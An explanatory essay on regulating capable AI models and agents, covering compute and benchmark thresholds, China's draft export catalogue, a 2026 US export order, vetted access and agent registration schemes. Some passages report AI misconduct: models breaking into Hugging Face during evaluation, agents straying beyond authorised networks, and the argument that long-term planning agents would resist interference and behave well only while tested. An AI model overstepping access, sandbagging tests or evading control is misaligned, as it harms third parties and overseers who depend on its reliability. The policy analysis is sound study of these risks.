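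In June 2024, the UK's National Crime Agency led an operation that reported 690 internet addresses to service providers, which had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week. In March 2025, Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% over two years, but some attackers had already turned to alternatives such as Sliver, which is free to download.

Makers can control their software after a sale much more effectively when every copy depends on them. When Australian police shut down Imminent Monitor in 2019, it stopped working on devices around the world. Huddleston could similarly switch off individual copies of NanoCore until his customers removed the check. With free software such as Sliver, the maker may have no list of customers and no way to switch off copies.

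### Villager

In September 2025 the security company Straiker described Villager, an AI agent for penetration testing. People had downloaded it about 11,000 times in two months from PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Villager connects a language model to a standard collection of hacking tools. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and the agent divides it into steps, chooses the tools and changes its plan according to what it finds. It runs the tools in temporary environments that erase themselves after 24 hours, which could help a tester clean up or an intruder destroy evidence.

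Straiker traced Villager to Cyberspike, a Chinese group whose earlier product included the functions of AsyncRAT, an openly available RAT that can log keystrokes and take over webcams. This history is a reason for suspicion, but a weak one compared with the evidence in the RAT cases, because testers use such programs too. PyPI is also a far more ordinary place to publish software than HackForums. The download count is little help in estimating the number of users, let alone their intentions, because automated systems copy packages from PyPI and one person may download a package many times.

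Prosecutors could also lose their best evidence with agents like Villager. Many of Grubbs's customers didn't know how to get into a computer unnoticed, so they needed help from nineteen volunteers. A beginner can ask a capable agent instead, and the author never has to answer a question. Records of those conversations might show what the customer wanted, but they wouldn't show what the author knew unless the author could read them.

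## Capability thresholds and vetted access for frontier AI

Villager relies on a language model to plan, so a government worried about such agents may prefer to regulate the model. One method is a capability threshold, where extra requirements apply to any model above a fixed level. Another is vetted access, in which a company or an official decides who may use a model's riskier abilities.

These methods address different parts of the risk. If p is the chance that a user causes serious harm with a model, and H is the amount of damage the user would then do, the expected harm is

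$$p \times H$$

A capability threshold identifies models for which H may be large. It can't separate the household from the thief, because both use the same model. Vetting is meant to keep p small by choosing who gets access.

### How a threshold works

A threshold needs a measurable proxy for power, a cutoff, and a duty for anyone above the cutoff. With a drink-driving limit, for example, blood alcohol is the proxy for bad driving, the law sets the cutoff, and people above it must not drive.

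For AI models the usual stand-in is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the model. A common estimate for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. A model with 2 trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens. But many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those. If the same model used 100 billion parameters at a time, it would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. A very large model can therefore be well below a compute threshold.

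Training compute is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and can't lower it by making the model do badly on a test. It is also a rough guide to ability. Its main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, then after four years a developer could match a model that had once taken 10²⁶ operations with about 1.2 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more computing time per task, neither of which adds to its training total.

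A threshold based on test scores is closer to what regulators care about than one based on computing power, but a developer that wants to avoid a licence has little reason to bring out its model's full ability in a test. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both reliable evaluations and the verification of computing workloads as unsolved problems. So a regulator may have to trust the developer's figures for either measure.

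### The figure of 10²⁶

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations into American policy in October 2023. Developers training a model with more computation than that had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights (the stored values of its parameters), and the results of safety tests. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because even a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

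In the same month, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, published the AI Diffusion rule. It used the 10²⁶ threshold again but imposed a heavier requirement. Companies would have needed licences to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) above the threshold, with exceptions for close allies. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. By June 2026 it had neither issued a replacement nor strictly enforced the old rule, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen.

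China's Commerce Ministry and Science Ministry used the figure in October 2026, in a draft list of technologies that companies may not freely export. Officials have therefore used it to decide when companies must report a model, get a licence for its weights or, in China's draft, get a licence for the technology behind it. The figure doesn't mark any known point at which models become dangerous. Officials probably reuse it mainly because they then don't have to defend a new one.

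### China's draft catalogue

In Announcement No. 48, published on 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, covering models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 14 proposed bans and 26 proposed restrictions. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies may not export technologies in the prohibited part of the catalogue at all, while those in the longer restricted part go through a review governed by other laws.

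The public could comment until 15 November, but a registration requirement began on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register with the ministry before they sell or license a listed technology abroad, or before its owner comes under foreign control. They must name the recipient and destination and describe the technology's intended use. The requirement also covers exports already under way.

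Foreign takeovers were probably included partly because of Manus, an AI agent built in China. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* in the magazine 南风窗, reports that the company behind Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities investigated and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it would remain independent. The dispute was about who would own the technology, and no one had accused the agent of harming anybody.

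For models, 荣 reports three restricted levels, any one of which is enough:

- at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- ability among the top ten in the world

A threshold based on rank avoids the problem of an outdated number because the cutoff moves as models improve. But a top-ten rule always covers ten models, even if the tenth is harmless or the eleventh is dangerous. A developer can also drop out of the top ten without changing its model, because a competitor has released a better one. Which models are covered also depends on which ranking officials use.

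荣 applies the levels to several Chinese models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The announcement exempts technology already in the public domain, and developers have published DeepSeek-V4-Pro and versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The draft would therefore mainly affect ERNIE 5.0, because its weights are private.

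Exempting models that anyone can download makes sense in a trade rule, since requiring a licence for them would achieve nothing. The same exemption would be odd in a safety rule, because nobody can recall a published model, whereas ERNIE's maker can still disconnect a customer who misuses it.

### The agent benchmarks

The restrictions on agents set numerical levels for functions that a specification normally just names. The table gives the levels in the ministry's annex as 荣 reports them. Meeting the level in any of the first three rows is enough for a restriction.

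| Technology | Reported level |
|---|---|
| Planning | Divides a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in the division and 90% success on the subtasks |
| Coordination | Runs at least 60 cooperating agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | Supports at least 200 third-party tools, chooses correctly at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |
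| Real-time decisions | All of the following: plans 20 steps deep or runs 10 agents at once; decides within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units; beats more than 90% of people on standard game benchmarks |

The planning level is lower than it may seem. If an agent succeeds at each subtask 90% of the time, the subtasks are independent and it can't retry, its chance of finishing a whole chain of 20 is

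$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

An agent could therefore meet the threshold while failing seven out of eight long jobs. An agent with 99% success on each subtask would finish about 82% of those jobs. The draft would treat both agents alike, although only the second could work for long without help.

The result also depends on how people count steps and tools. The household's shopping agent might split "food for the week" into 25 searches, comparisons and payments, or its designer might describe the same work as five larger subtasks. An agent with one tool for writing and running code can do much of what another needs 200 tools to do. A developer could also limit each plan to 19 steps and have the agent make a new plan when it finishes. Such tricks will be harder for some exporters, since a company that advertises 95% accuracy to customers can't easily report 85% to an official.

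None of these levels separates the household's agent from the thief's copy, because both plan equally well. The levels would also miss a simple extortion program that needs four tools and ten steps. 荣 expects the levels to affect mainly the office agents of large companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, if those companies transfer or install the technology abroad.

The real-time conditions have a clearer military motive, because a program that controls many units quickly in a strategy game may be useful for controlling drones. 荣 associates these conditions with defence technology but notes that they could also cover the engines behind game-playing systems from NetEase and Tencent, which already beat top professionals. The companies could still export the games themselves.

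### Tests of capability and tests of use

China's draft combines measures of ability with questions about what an agent is for and where a model's training data came from.

| Proposed control | Capability test | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain agents | High performance, as defined by the agent benchmarks | Specially or mainly used for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work |
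| Restriction on other agents | The agent benchmarks | None reported |
| Ban on certain models | None reported | Trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide a service |
| Restriction on other models | Compute, parameters or ranking | Trained on "important data", as an alternative |
| Ban on AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | The function itself | Whether the code is malicious |

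The agent ban, as reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), covers only agents that meet both the capability test and the use test, so it excludes a mediocre agent in a defence ministry and an excellent one in a supermarket. Under the phrase "specially or mainly used", officials would look at an agent's customers, whereas under the Wassenaar phrase "specially designed" they would look at its development history. A company that sells the same agent to a power grid and a thousand shops could then dispute what "mainly" means.

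This use test doesn't separate harmful agents from helpful ones. An agent that protects a power station from hackers would be a clear candidate for the ban, even though it is very helpful. According to Global Times, the aim is to stop core technology from leaving China. An end-use control can therefore be precise and still be unrelated to whether an agent harms anyone.

The ban on malicious code generation does concern harm. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation that such technology could help people attack sensitive systems or get around national defences, especially if it reached hostile groups. AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would be restricted rather than banned, presumably because defenders need it so often. But an antivirus company may also generate virus variants to test whether its scanner recognises them. "Malicious" describes the code's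 intended use, so an official would have to look beyond the generator to decide whether the word applies.

How a model is supplied also matters, because the ministry mainly asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export, but letting the customer use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests to the model) would not. A developer that installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad may get an automatic licence, and new open-source releases would get one too.

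A foreign thief could therefore use a restricted Chinese model over the internet without anyone needing an export licence. The draft would keep the model's inner workings in China but still let foreigners pay to use it. It would do little to reduce misuse, except that the developer could still monitor the thief's account and close it.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States, by contrast, restricted online access itself. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were immediately subject to export controls. Anthropic would need a licence to supply them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreigner inside it. According to the Shenzhen bulletin, the company also had to file a separate, verified application for each transaction.

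Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world. American companies and laboratories lost access too. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

The stated reason for the order was national security. Officials feared that users linked to the armed forces of countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to the 6 July issue of 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). The order matched that fear badly, because it required a licence for a French hospital or a Canadian student in Boston but not for a criminal with an American passport. Anthropic could apply the nationality test only by shutting everyone out, so the order also cut off people it didn't cover.

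The order named two models instead of setting a threshold. Naming a model avoids arguments about operations and benchmarks, and a developer can't escape by staying just below a threshold. But other developers can't tell from the names whether their models will be next. The June issue of the bulletin suggested that officials had used 4E091, the category created by the AI Diffusion rule, but this was a guess and conflicts with ICTRecht's reading of the order. The order was hard to reconcile with BIS's advice that running testing software from an American server isn't an export.

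The government eased the controls on 26 June by letting Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and withdrew them completely on 30 June. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported the next day that both models would return to their users. According to the July bulletin, Lutnick's second letter linked the release to three promises by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards and release procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity promptly.

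None of those promises required Anthropic to make the models less capable. The government had treated the models as too dangerous for any foreigner to use without a licence, and 18 days later it let foreigners use them without one because it had new assurances about the company's conduct. It may also have been responding to the harm caused by the shutdown. A description of what the models could do would have been the same on both dates.

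Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the need for thorough safety testing but strongly objected to the government choosing companies' customers. OpenAI, already under similar pressure, had delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 and was offering limited use to a very small number of officially vetted partners.

### One model under two access rules

In November 2026 Anthropic released two products that show how a developer can separate access from capability. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2 instead.

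A threshold based on compute, parameters or rank would give the same result for Fable and Mythos because they share one model, but a buyer who tested both products would find a difference. If a security firm asks for code that exploits a flaw in a hospital's mail server, Fable's safeguards may block the request, while Mythos is meant for customers with a professional reason to make it. Both products have the ability, but Fable's users have more trouble accessing it. A specification could therefore record this difference only if it described the product rather than the model alone.

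That difference reflects Anthropic's judgement about which groups of customers are safe enough to serve, but it still doesn't show what a particular customer wants. It also covers only certain dangers. The thief who orders forty phones with stolen logins asks for nothing that looks like hacking or biology, so safeguards in those fields are unlikely to interfere.

Under Anthropic's public rule, organisations can apply for access, and eligibility depends on their field of work. OpenAI's comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and was also open to individuals, who could verify their identity online. Companies could ask an OpenAI representative to approve a whole team. An identity check establishes who would be responsible for misuse, while a check on the applicant's field gives some evidence of a legitimate need. Neither establishes that a network's owner has agreed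 to a test.

The partners who received GPT-5.6 in June had to satisfy both OpenAI and the government, and OpenAI limited how fast they could use the model. Rate limits are a useful addition to vetting because they work even when vetting fails. An impostor who can make 100 requests a day will do less damage than one who can run thousands of agents at once.

### What vetting adds

The main argument for vetting is that a developer often can't tell from a request alone whether the person making it intends harm. A penetration tester working for a hospital and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words. If the developer refuses both, the tester is worse equipped, but if it helps both, the criminal gets the exploit. Knowing something about who is asking lets the developer respond to them differently.

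Reuel and colleagues list the "detection and authorization of dual-use capability at inference time" as another open problem. At inference time, when a model is answering a request, the developer has to recognise that the answer would draw on a dangerous ability and determine whether the user is entitled to it. Vetting customers in advance partly settles whether they are entitled, and it lets a person check documents over several days instead of leaving software to decide in a fraction of a second.

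It can also improve the odds considerably. In an invented example, 2,000 organisations apply for access, and 20 of them are fronts for criminals. The reviewers reject 90% of the fronts but also 10% of the honest applicants. They admit 2 fronts and 1,782 honest organisations, so the proportion of fronts falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The likelihood ratio of passing the review is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.11$$

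which means that a criminal applicant is about a ninth as likely to pass as an honest one. No function in the earlier lists could have done this, because all the applicants want the same functions.

The drawback is that 198 honest organisations lose access. They probably include many of the smallest and newest, which have few clients and little paperwork. A lone researcher who finds serious flaws may deserve access more than a large consultancy does but submit a weaker application.

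Vetting also lets the developer monitor a customer's account after approval and close it, which Fortra couldn't do with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Someone who steals a password to a hosted model can use the model only until the provider notices.

### Impostors and resold accounts

The two fronts in the example would make up a tiny share of the approved customers, but one mistake by the reviewers could matter more than hundreds of correct decisions, because a criminal group with a capable agent can attack many victims. Reviewers also approve an organisation based on what it is doing now, and it may later change owners or take on a dishonest client.

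Approving one organisation can give many people access. If each of the 1,784 successful applicants gave access to 50 employees, about 89,000 people could use the model, and the reviewers might not have examined any of them individually. If one of them sold a login, the buyer wouldn't have to persuade anyone of an honest purpose, because the account would already be approved.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers used cheap open models, and others used illicitly resold access to models. The report doesn't establish that anybody had resold access to a vetted product such as Mythos, but it does show that an account isn't reliable evidence of who is using it.

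Developers can make resale harder by tying an account to particular devices or by periodically rechecking identity. They could also ask for evidence that the client has agreed to each test, which would come much closer to checking that the test is authorised. That would slow down honest testers, and a determined impostor might forge the evidence.

### The head start over open models

Open-weight models put a more basic limit on vetting, because anybody can download the weights, use them without an account, and often train the safeguards away. Khawam notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights. A criminal whom Anthropic turns away can wait for an open model that is good enough.

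The wait is fairly short. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a larger gap in cybersecurity alone. The cybersecurity figure is more relevant to a product like Mythos, though Epoch published it in October and the gap may have changed since.

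Vetting can therefore give defenders some time, and the value of that time depends on what they do with it. Suppose a hospital uses a vetted model to find 60 serious flaws in its systems and can repair 10 a month. With a six-month head start, it repairs them all before criminals have a model of similar strength, but with three months, 30 flaws remain. A hospital without approved access gets no head start, and may be in more danger than before if criminals get the model through a resold account.

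A government could try to lengthen the gap by restricting open releases, but it would need other countries to do the same. China's draft would instead exempt published models and automatically license new open-source releases. An American threshold would have little effect on a model that a Chinese company has already put online.

Vetting also does very little to protect against misaligned agents. A reviewer examines the customer, who may be honest, and approval gives that customer's agent access to a more permissive model. If a hospital's agent strays from the hospital's network into a supplier's, fewer safeguards are there to stop it. OpenAI was evaluating its own models when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and no vetting programme would have refused a developer access to its own models.

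## Registering and licensing AI agents

A company can vet the people who use its model, but an agent that a customer builds on the model may act for months on strangers' systems. Several proposals would therefore regulate the agent itself. Under registration, whoever is responsible for an agent gives certain details to an official or a private registry. Under licensing, an official can also refuse permission. The proposals differ widely in which agents they cover, what an applicant has to show, and what effect a refusal has.

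### The AI AGENT Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Mark Warner released as a draft on 29 June 2026. It is mainly a consumer and competition bill. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to let each user appoint an outside agent to shop, post or change settings for them. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before the agent used the platform's interface.

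A company that sells shopping agents to households would register as their provider. The draft counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so a household that built its own agent would apparently have to register too. The FTC could accept self-attestation, in which providers declare that they meet the terms. The FTC or an approved private certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, and the draft doesn't clearly require the agent to wait for the result.

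A registered agent would have to protect the user's data, act with ordinary care, and keep real-time records of its actions for the user. It couldn't benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or go against the user's instructions. Users could withdraw their consent, and no contract could waive these duties.

The FTC could deregister a provider that broke these duties or whose agent did. Platforms could refuse an unregistered agent, an agent whose user had withdrawn consent, or one that repeatedly helped with fraud. They could also refuse an agent that failed their security standards, but they would have to explain the refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem. The provider could appeal.

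Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its commerce committee the same day. It is still pending there, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

### China's Implementation Opinions and the planned standard

Chinese policy covers more kinds of agent but is less definite. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued Implementation Opinions that define agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the Opinions in full.

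An agent owner's obligations depend on where the agent is used. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses to permit, and can require companies to file details of an agent, test it and recall it if it is faulty. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely mostly on companies' own assessments and on the rules of the platforms that distribute agents.

The Opinions also call on officials to "explore" registration platforms, which would give agents digital identities and record their developers, certificates and capabilities. The record of an agent's capabilities would be a capability specification. Anyone who looked up an agent could learn that it makes payments, but not whether the money belongs to the person who ordered the payment.

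The Opinions are policy rather than law. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* summarises a Caixin magazine analysis that treats them as a supporting document for the government's wider plan to spread AI through the economy. In the same summary, the lawyer Wang Xinrui suggests that narrow laws could deal with typical risks while products change so quickly.

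Binding rules may come sooner from a mandatory Chinese standard on the basic security of agents. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), issued on 27 June, lists it among 29 planned standards but sets no requirements itself. The drafters, who include China Mobile and the national centre that responds to computer emergencies, have 18 months, so the standard would be due in late December 2027. Chinese standard setters have also published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*.

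### Werbach's registry and agent identifiers

Neither of those governments offers owners much of a reward for registering, apart from access to platforms in the American case. The legal scholar Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a registry that owners would have their own reasons to join. It has three tiers:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, so that a court or an injured person can tell which agent acted.
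- Standard registration records more about the agent and gives its owner legal protections. One is limited liability, which caps what the owner can lose, although a court could remove the cap in cases of abuse.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, a guarantee of money for people the agent harms, and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes.

Werbach models the system on company law, in which registration creates an entity that others can deal with and sue. The records would also help insurers, who can't price the risk of an agent they can't identify. Werbach expects insurance to keep the system going without a government order. The system is still an academic proposal, as is a related design from an August 2026 workshop.

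Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe that design, in which identifiers work like number plates. An agent would carry a code that means little to a stranger, but a third-party registry could link the code to a legally responsible person. A shop could ignore the code when selling a pair of socks, check only that it exists for a larger order, and ask a bank's agent for proof of authority before a large transfer. The registry would keep sensitive details confidential and disclose them through a legal process if the agent caused harm.

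Identifying agents is harder than giving cars number plates, because an owner can clone an agent in a second, split it into versions or merge it with another agent. Some agents also exist for only milliseconds. Hadfield and colleagues want each agent's identifier to record which agents it came from, so that a registry could trace a harmful copy back through them.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

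The strictest proposal comes from Michael Cohen (not the Fred Cohen who studied computer viruses), Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024). They consider agents that choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. Their proposal has no registration form because they think no applicant could show enough to establish that such an agent is safe. If the agent seeks as much reward as possible and people can withhold the reward, it has an incentive to stop people from interfering, and a capable enough agent might succeed.

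Testing wouldn't settle whether an agent is dangerous. An agent that recognised the test could behave well until it was over, and a test realistic enough to give the agent a real chance to escape human control would itself be dangerous. The five researchers therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and closely control the resources needed to make them. Regulators would estimate how dangerous an agent would be from the resources needed to make it, since they couldn't safely measure the danger once the agent was built.

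Under the ban, a capability is reason enough to refuse an agent, whatever its owner wants. The argument for the ban depends on a version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. If the thesis holds for an agent, an inspector doesn't need to know that agent's purpose. But it is hard to decide which agents the thesis holds for. Developers train today's agents partly to imitate human writing and partly by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and it isn't clear how much dangerous long-term planning this produces. The ban would also miss the thief's agent, because it needs only a few minutes to order its forty phones.

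| Proposal | What triggers it | What the applicant must show | What refusal means | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Acting for a user through a large platform's interface | Compliance with the duties, perhaps by self-attestation | Platforms may shut the agent out | Bill in a Senate committee since July 2026 |
| China's Opinions | Mainly use in a sensitive sector or key industry | Filed details and test results, where regulators require them | No permission for that use, or a recall | Policy since May 2026, with the registry still an idea |
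| China's security standard | Not yet settled | Compliance with security requirements | Sellers can't lawfully sell a non-compliant product | Due around the end of 2027 |
| Werbach's registry | The owner's choice | More at each tier, up to a bond | The owner does without the legal protections | Academic proposal |
| Ban on long-term planners | High capability combined with long-term planning | Nothing would be enough | Nobody may build the agent | Academic proposal |

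### Definitions by function, with one exception

Most of these proposals define the agents they cover by function. The five functions in China's definition fit the household's shopping agent and the thief's copy equally well. So does Werbach's description of agents as systems that plan, act and interact with limited human oversight. China's export draft quantifies similar functions, but it also fits both agents. Long-term planning doesn't distinguish good intent from bad either, since a pension fund or a blackmailer could use it.

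The AI AGENT Act is different because its definition includes authorisation, which a capability specification leaves out. The draft covers software that a user has "expressly authorized" to deal with a platform in a way that is transparent, limited in scope and revocable. The thief's agent falls outside this definition because the people whose logins it uses have not authorised it.

An official still can't tell from the software whether the user has given permission. The draft leaves the FTC to write rules for verifying that a request comes from the user, and a thief who has the user's password, and perhaps their phone, can look much like the user. The definition also depends only on the user's permission. Amazon's refusal to admit Perplexity's assistant would have mattered much less under the draft, because a large platform would have to admit agents that met the terms.

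### Whether the added duties change the design

Every regime except the ban adds duties to its definition, such as identity, records, security and a way to stop the agent. An inspector could find some of these in a design document. They may help to tell a helpful design from a harmful one, or they may only help people find the owner afterwards.

An identifier links an agent to its owner. It doesn't change what the agent does, just as a number plate doesn't change how a car drives, and a harmful agent can have one too. CyberScoop describes the Senate draft as a way for people to "establish human ownership" of agents, which is a fair account of what an identifier can achieve. Once most honest owners have registered, though, an agent with no identifier is more likely to belong to someone with something to hide.

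Records also work the same way in both kinds of agent. They matter only when somebody reads them, and the June draft gives them to the user. Under the draft, an agent need not hand over records that the user has told it to delete. This protects the privacy of a household that doesn't want to keep a list of its medicines. It also lets the thief erase the agent's record of the order for forty phones, although the shop would keep its own.

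A criminal would want a stop button too, so having one would distinguish helpful designs from harmful ones only if someone other than the owner could press it. The Senate draft comes close to this by letting platforms refuse an agent and the FTC deregister its provider, but these powers only restrict the agent's access and leave it running. China's Opinions go further by calling for tools that can block an agent's improper behaviour and help people recover from it, but they don't settle who would operate them.

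The duty of loyalty is the only one that separates agents by the ends they serve. Suppose a platform offers its users a free shopping agent that favours sellers who pay the platform a commission. That agent breaks the duty, while an otherwise identical agent that looks for the best price does not. The duty therefore separates harmful agents from helpful ones, but only for harm to the user. A thief's agent that serves the thief loyally does not break it. The draft addresses such an agent only through the definition, the platforms' right to exclude agents that repeatedly help with fraud, and a group of federal agencies instructed to develop proposals on fraud, misuse and mistakes that harm businesses or the government.

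Loyalty is also hard to verify. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Goodman (2026) notes that an agent that makes a plausible mistake about what the user wants may look just like one that favours its provider. An agent might buy the more expensive of two coffees because the seller pays commission, or because the household has bought that brand twice before. Goodman adds that no reliable record of an agent's reasoning exists yet, and that when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to one of them. The bill directs the government's standards institute to find or write standards for auditable records of agents' actions. Such records could show that the agent bought the more expensive coffee, but not necessarily why.

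### Why honest owners might register and criminals might not

Registration can separate honest owners from malicious ones even if it doesn't separate helpful agent designs from harmful ones. Economists call an action a signal when it reveals something about the people who choose it, because it benefits one kind of person and not another. Registration is a signal if honest owners benefit from it overall, while malicious owners expect to lose more from being traced than they gain from registering.

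Let G be what an owner gains by registering, c the cost of registering, Δq the amount by which registration raises the chance that investigators trace a crime to the owner, and L the loss if they do. An honest owner, who commits no crime, registers if G is greater than c. A malicious owner stays away if

$$G < c + \Delta q \times L$$

The table uses invented figures for one year. G is the value of access to large platforms. Registration normally raises the chance of tracing a crime by 40 percentage points.

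| Owner | Gain | Cost | Expected loss from being traced | Result as the owner sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest company | £1,000 | £200 | £0 | £800 better off |
| Honest hobbyist | £150 | £200 | £0 | £50 worse off |
| Thief, using a real name | £5,000 | £200 | 0.40 × £30,000 = £12,000 | £7,200 worse off |
| Thief, using a stolen identity | £5,000 | £500 | 0.05 × £30,000 = £1,500 | £3,000 better off |
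| Intruder who doesn't use platforms | £0 | £200 | 0.40 × £30,000 = £12,000 | £12,200 worse off |
| Honest owner of a misaligned agent | £1,000 | £200 | £0, since the owner suspects nothing | £800 better off |

Registration works as intended in the rows for the honest company and the thief with a real name, because the company registers and the thief doesn't. This signal comes entirely from the owners' circumstances, so it would work even if no inspector could tell their agents apart.

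The result depends on how the penalty compares with the gain. A thief who could make £50,000 through a registered agent would come out £37,800 ahead even under a real name, so a fixed penalty deters small crimes better than large ones. The Senate draft partly accounts for this by counting each affected user as a separate violation when the FTC sets a fine, so a provider that harmed more users would face a larger fine.

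Using this signal also excludes some honest people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 owners are thieves, and 90 of the honest owners are hobbyists who find registration too expensive. If 4 of the thieves register with stolen identities, the registry contains 900 honest owners and 4 thieves, so about 0.4% of registered owners are thieves. Among the 96 unregistered owners, 6 are thieves, or about 6%. A platform that refuses unregistered agents keeps out those 6 thieves and the 90 hobbyists. That may be worthwhile for a shop that handles payments, but a free encyclopedia might reasonably prefer to let everyone in.

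### Stolen identities

The thief in the fourth row spends an extra £300 on somebody else's identity and then registers. Investigators trace the agent to a retired teacher who has never heard of it. With the stolen identity, the thief would stay away only if registration still raised the chance of tracing the crime by more than 15 percentage points, since

$$\frac{5{,}000 - 500}{30{,}000} = 0.15$$

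A registry with weak identity checks may be worse than none, because a thief could register an agent under false details and make it look legitimate. Registries that rely on self-attestation are particularly vulnerable. Even if the FTC or a certifier found the false details within 180 days, that could be too late to stop a thief who needs the agent for only one afternoon.

Stricter checks would raise Δq again, but they would also raise c for everyone. Hadfield and colleagues warn that identity checks across the whole economy would be onerous and hard to apply evenly, and they worry about the extra trouble for people who have to prove they aren't agents. They propose asking for stronger proof only when more is at stake, as a bank asks for a passport to open an account but a market seller doesn't ask for one to sell apples. In the example, a shop could let any registered agent buy one phone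 but ask for stronger proof before it buys forty.

Werbach's bond offers protection that doesn't depend on finding the owner. Suppose the bond is a £10,000 deposit that costs the owner £500 a year in lost interest, and victims have an even chance of proving their case and taking the money. The thief with the stolen identity now expects to lose another £5,500 and ends up £2,500 worse off, unless the deposit was stolen too. The honest company still comes out £300 ahead, but a smaller company that gained only £600 from registering would now lose £100 and drop out.

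If a surety company's guarantee replaced the deposit, the company would risk its own money and so have a reason to investigate applicants. It might do this better than a government office with thousands of forms to process, but it might also refuse newcomers with no history, a problem lone researchers also face when they apply for vetted access to a model.

### Attackers who need no lawful access

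The intruder in the fifth row doesn't register, because the right to use a platform's official interface is useless to someone breaking into a hospital's network. Registration still separates this owner from the honest ones, but that doesn't protect the hospital, which wasn't admitting either kind of agent anyway.

Supporters reply that platforms can refuse unregistered agents, as the Senate draft would allow. Refusing them helps most where an agent needs to do business openly. For example, the thief with the stolen logins needs a shop to accept the order, so a shop that admits only registered agents has some control over the thief's agent.

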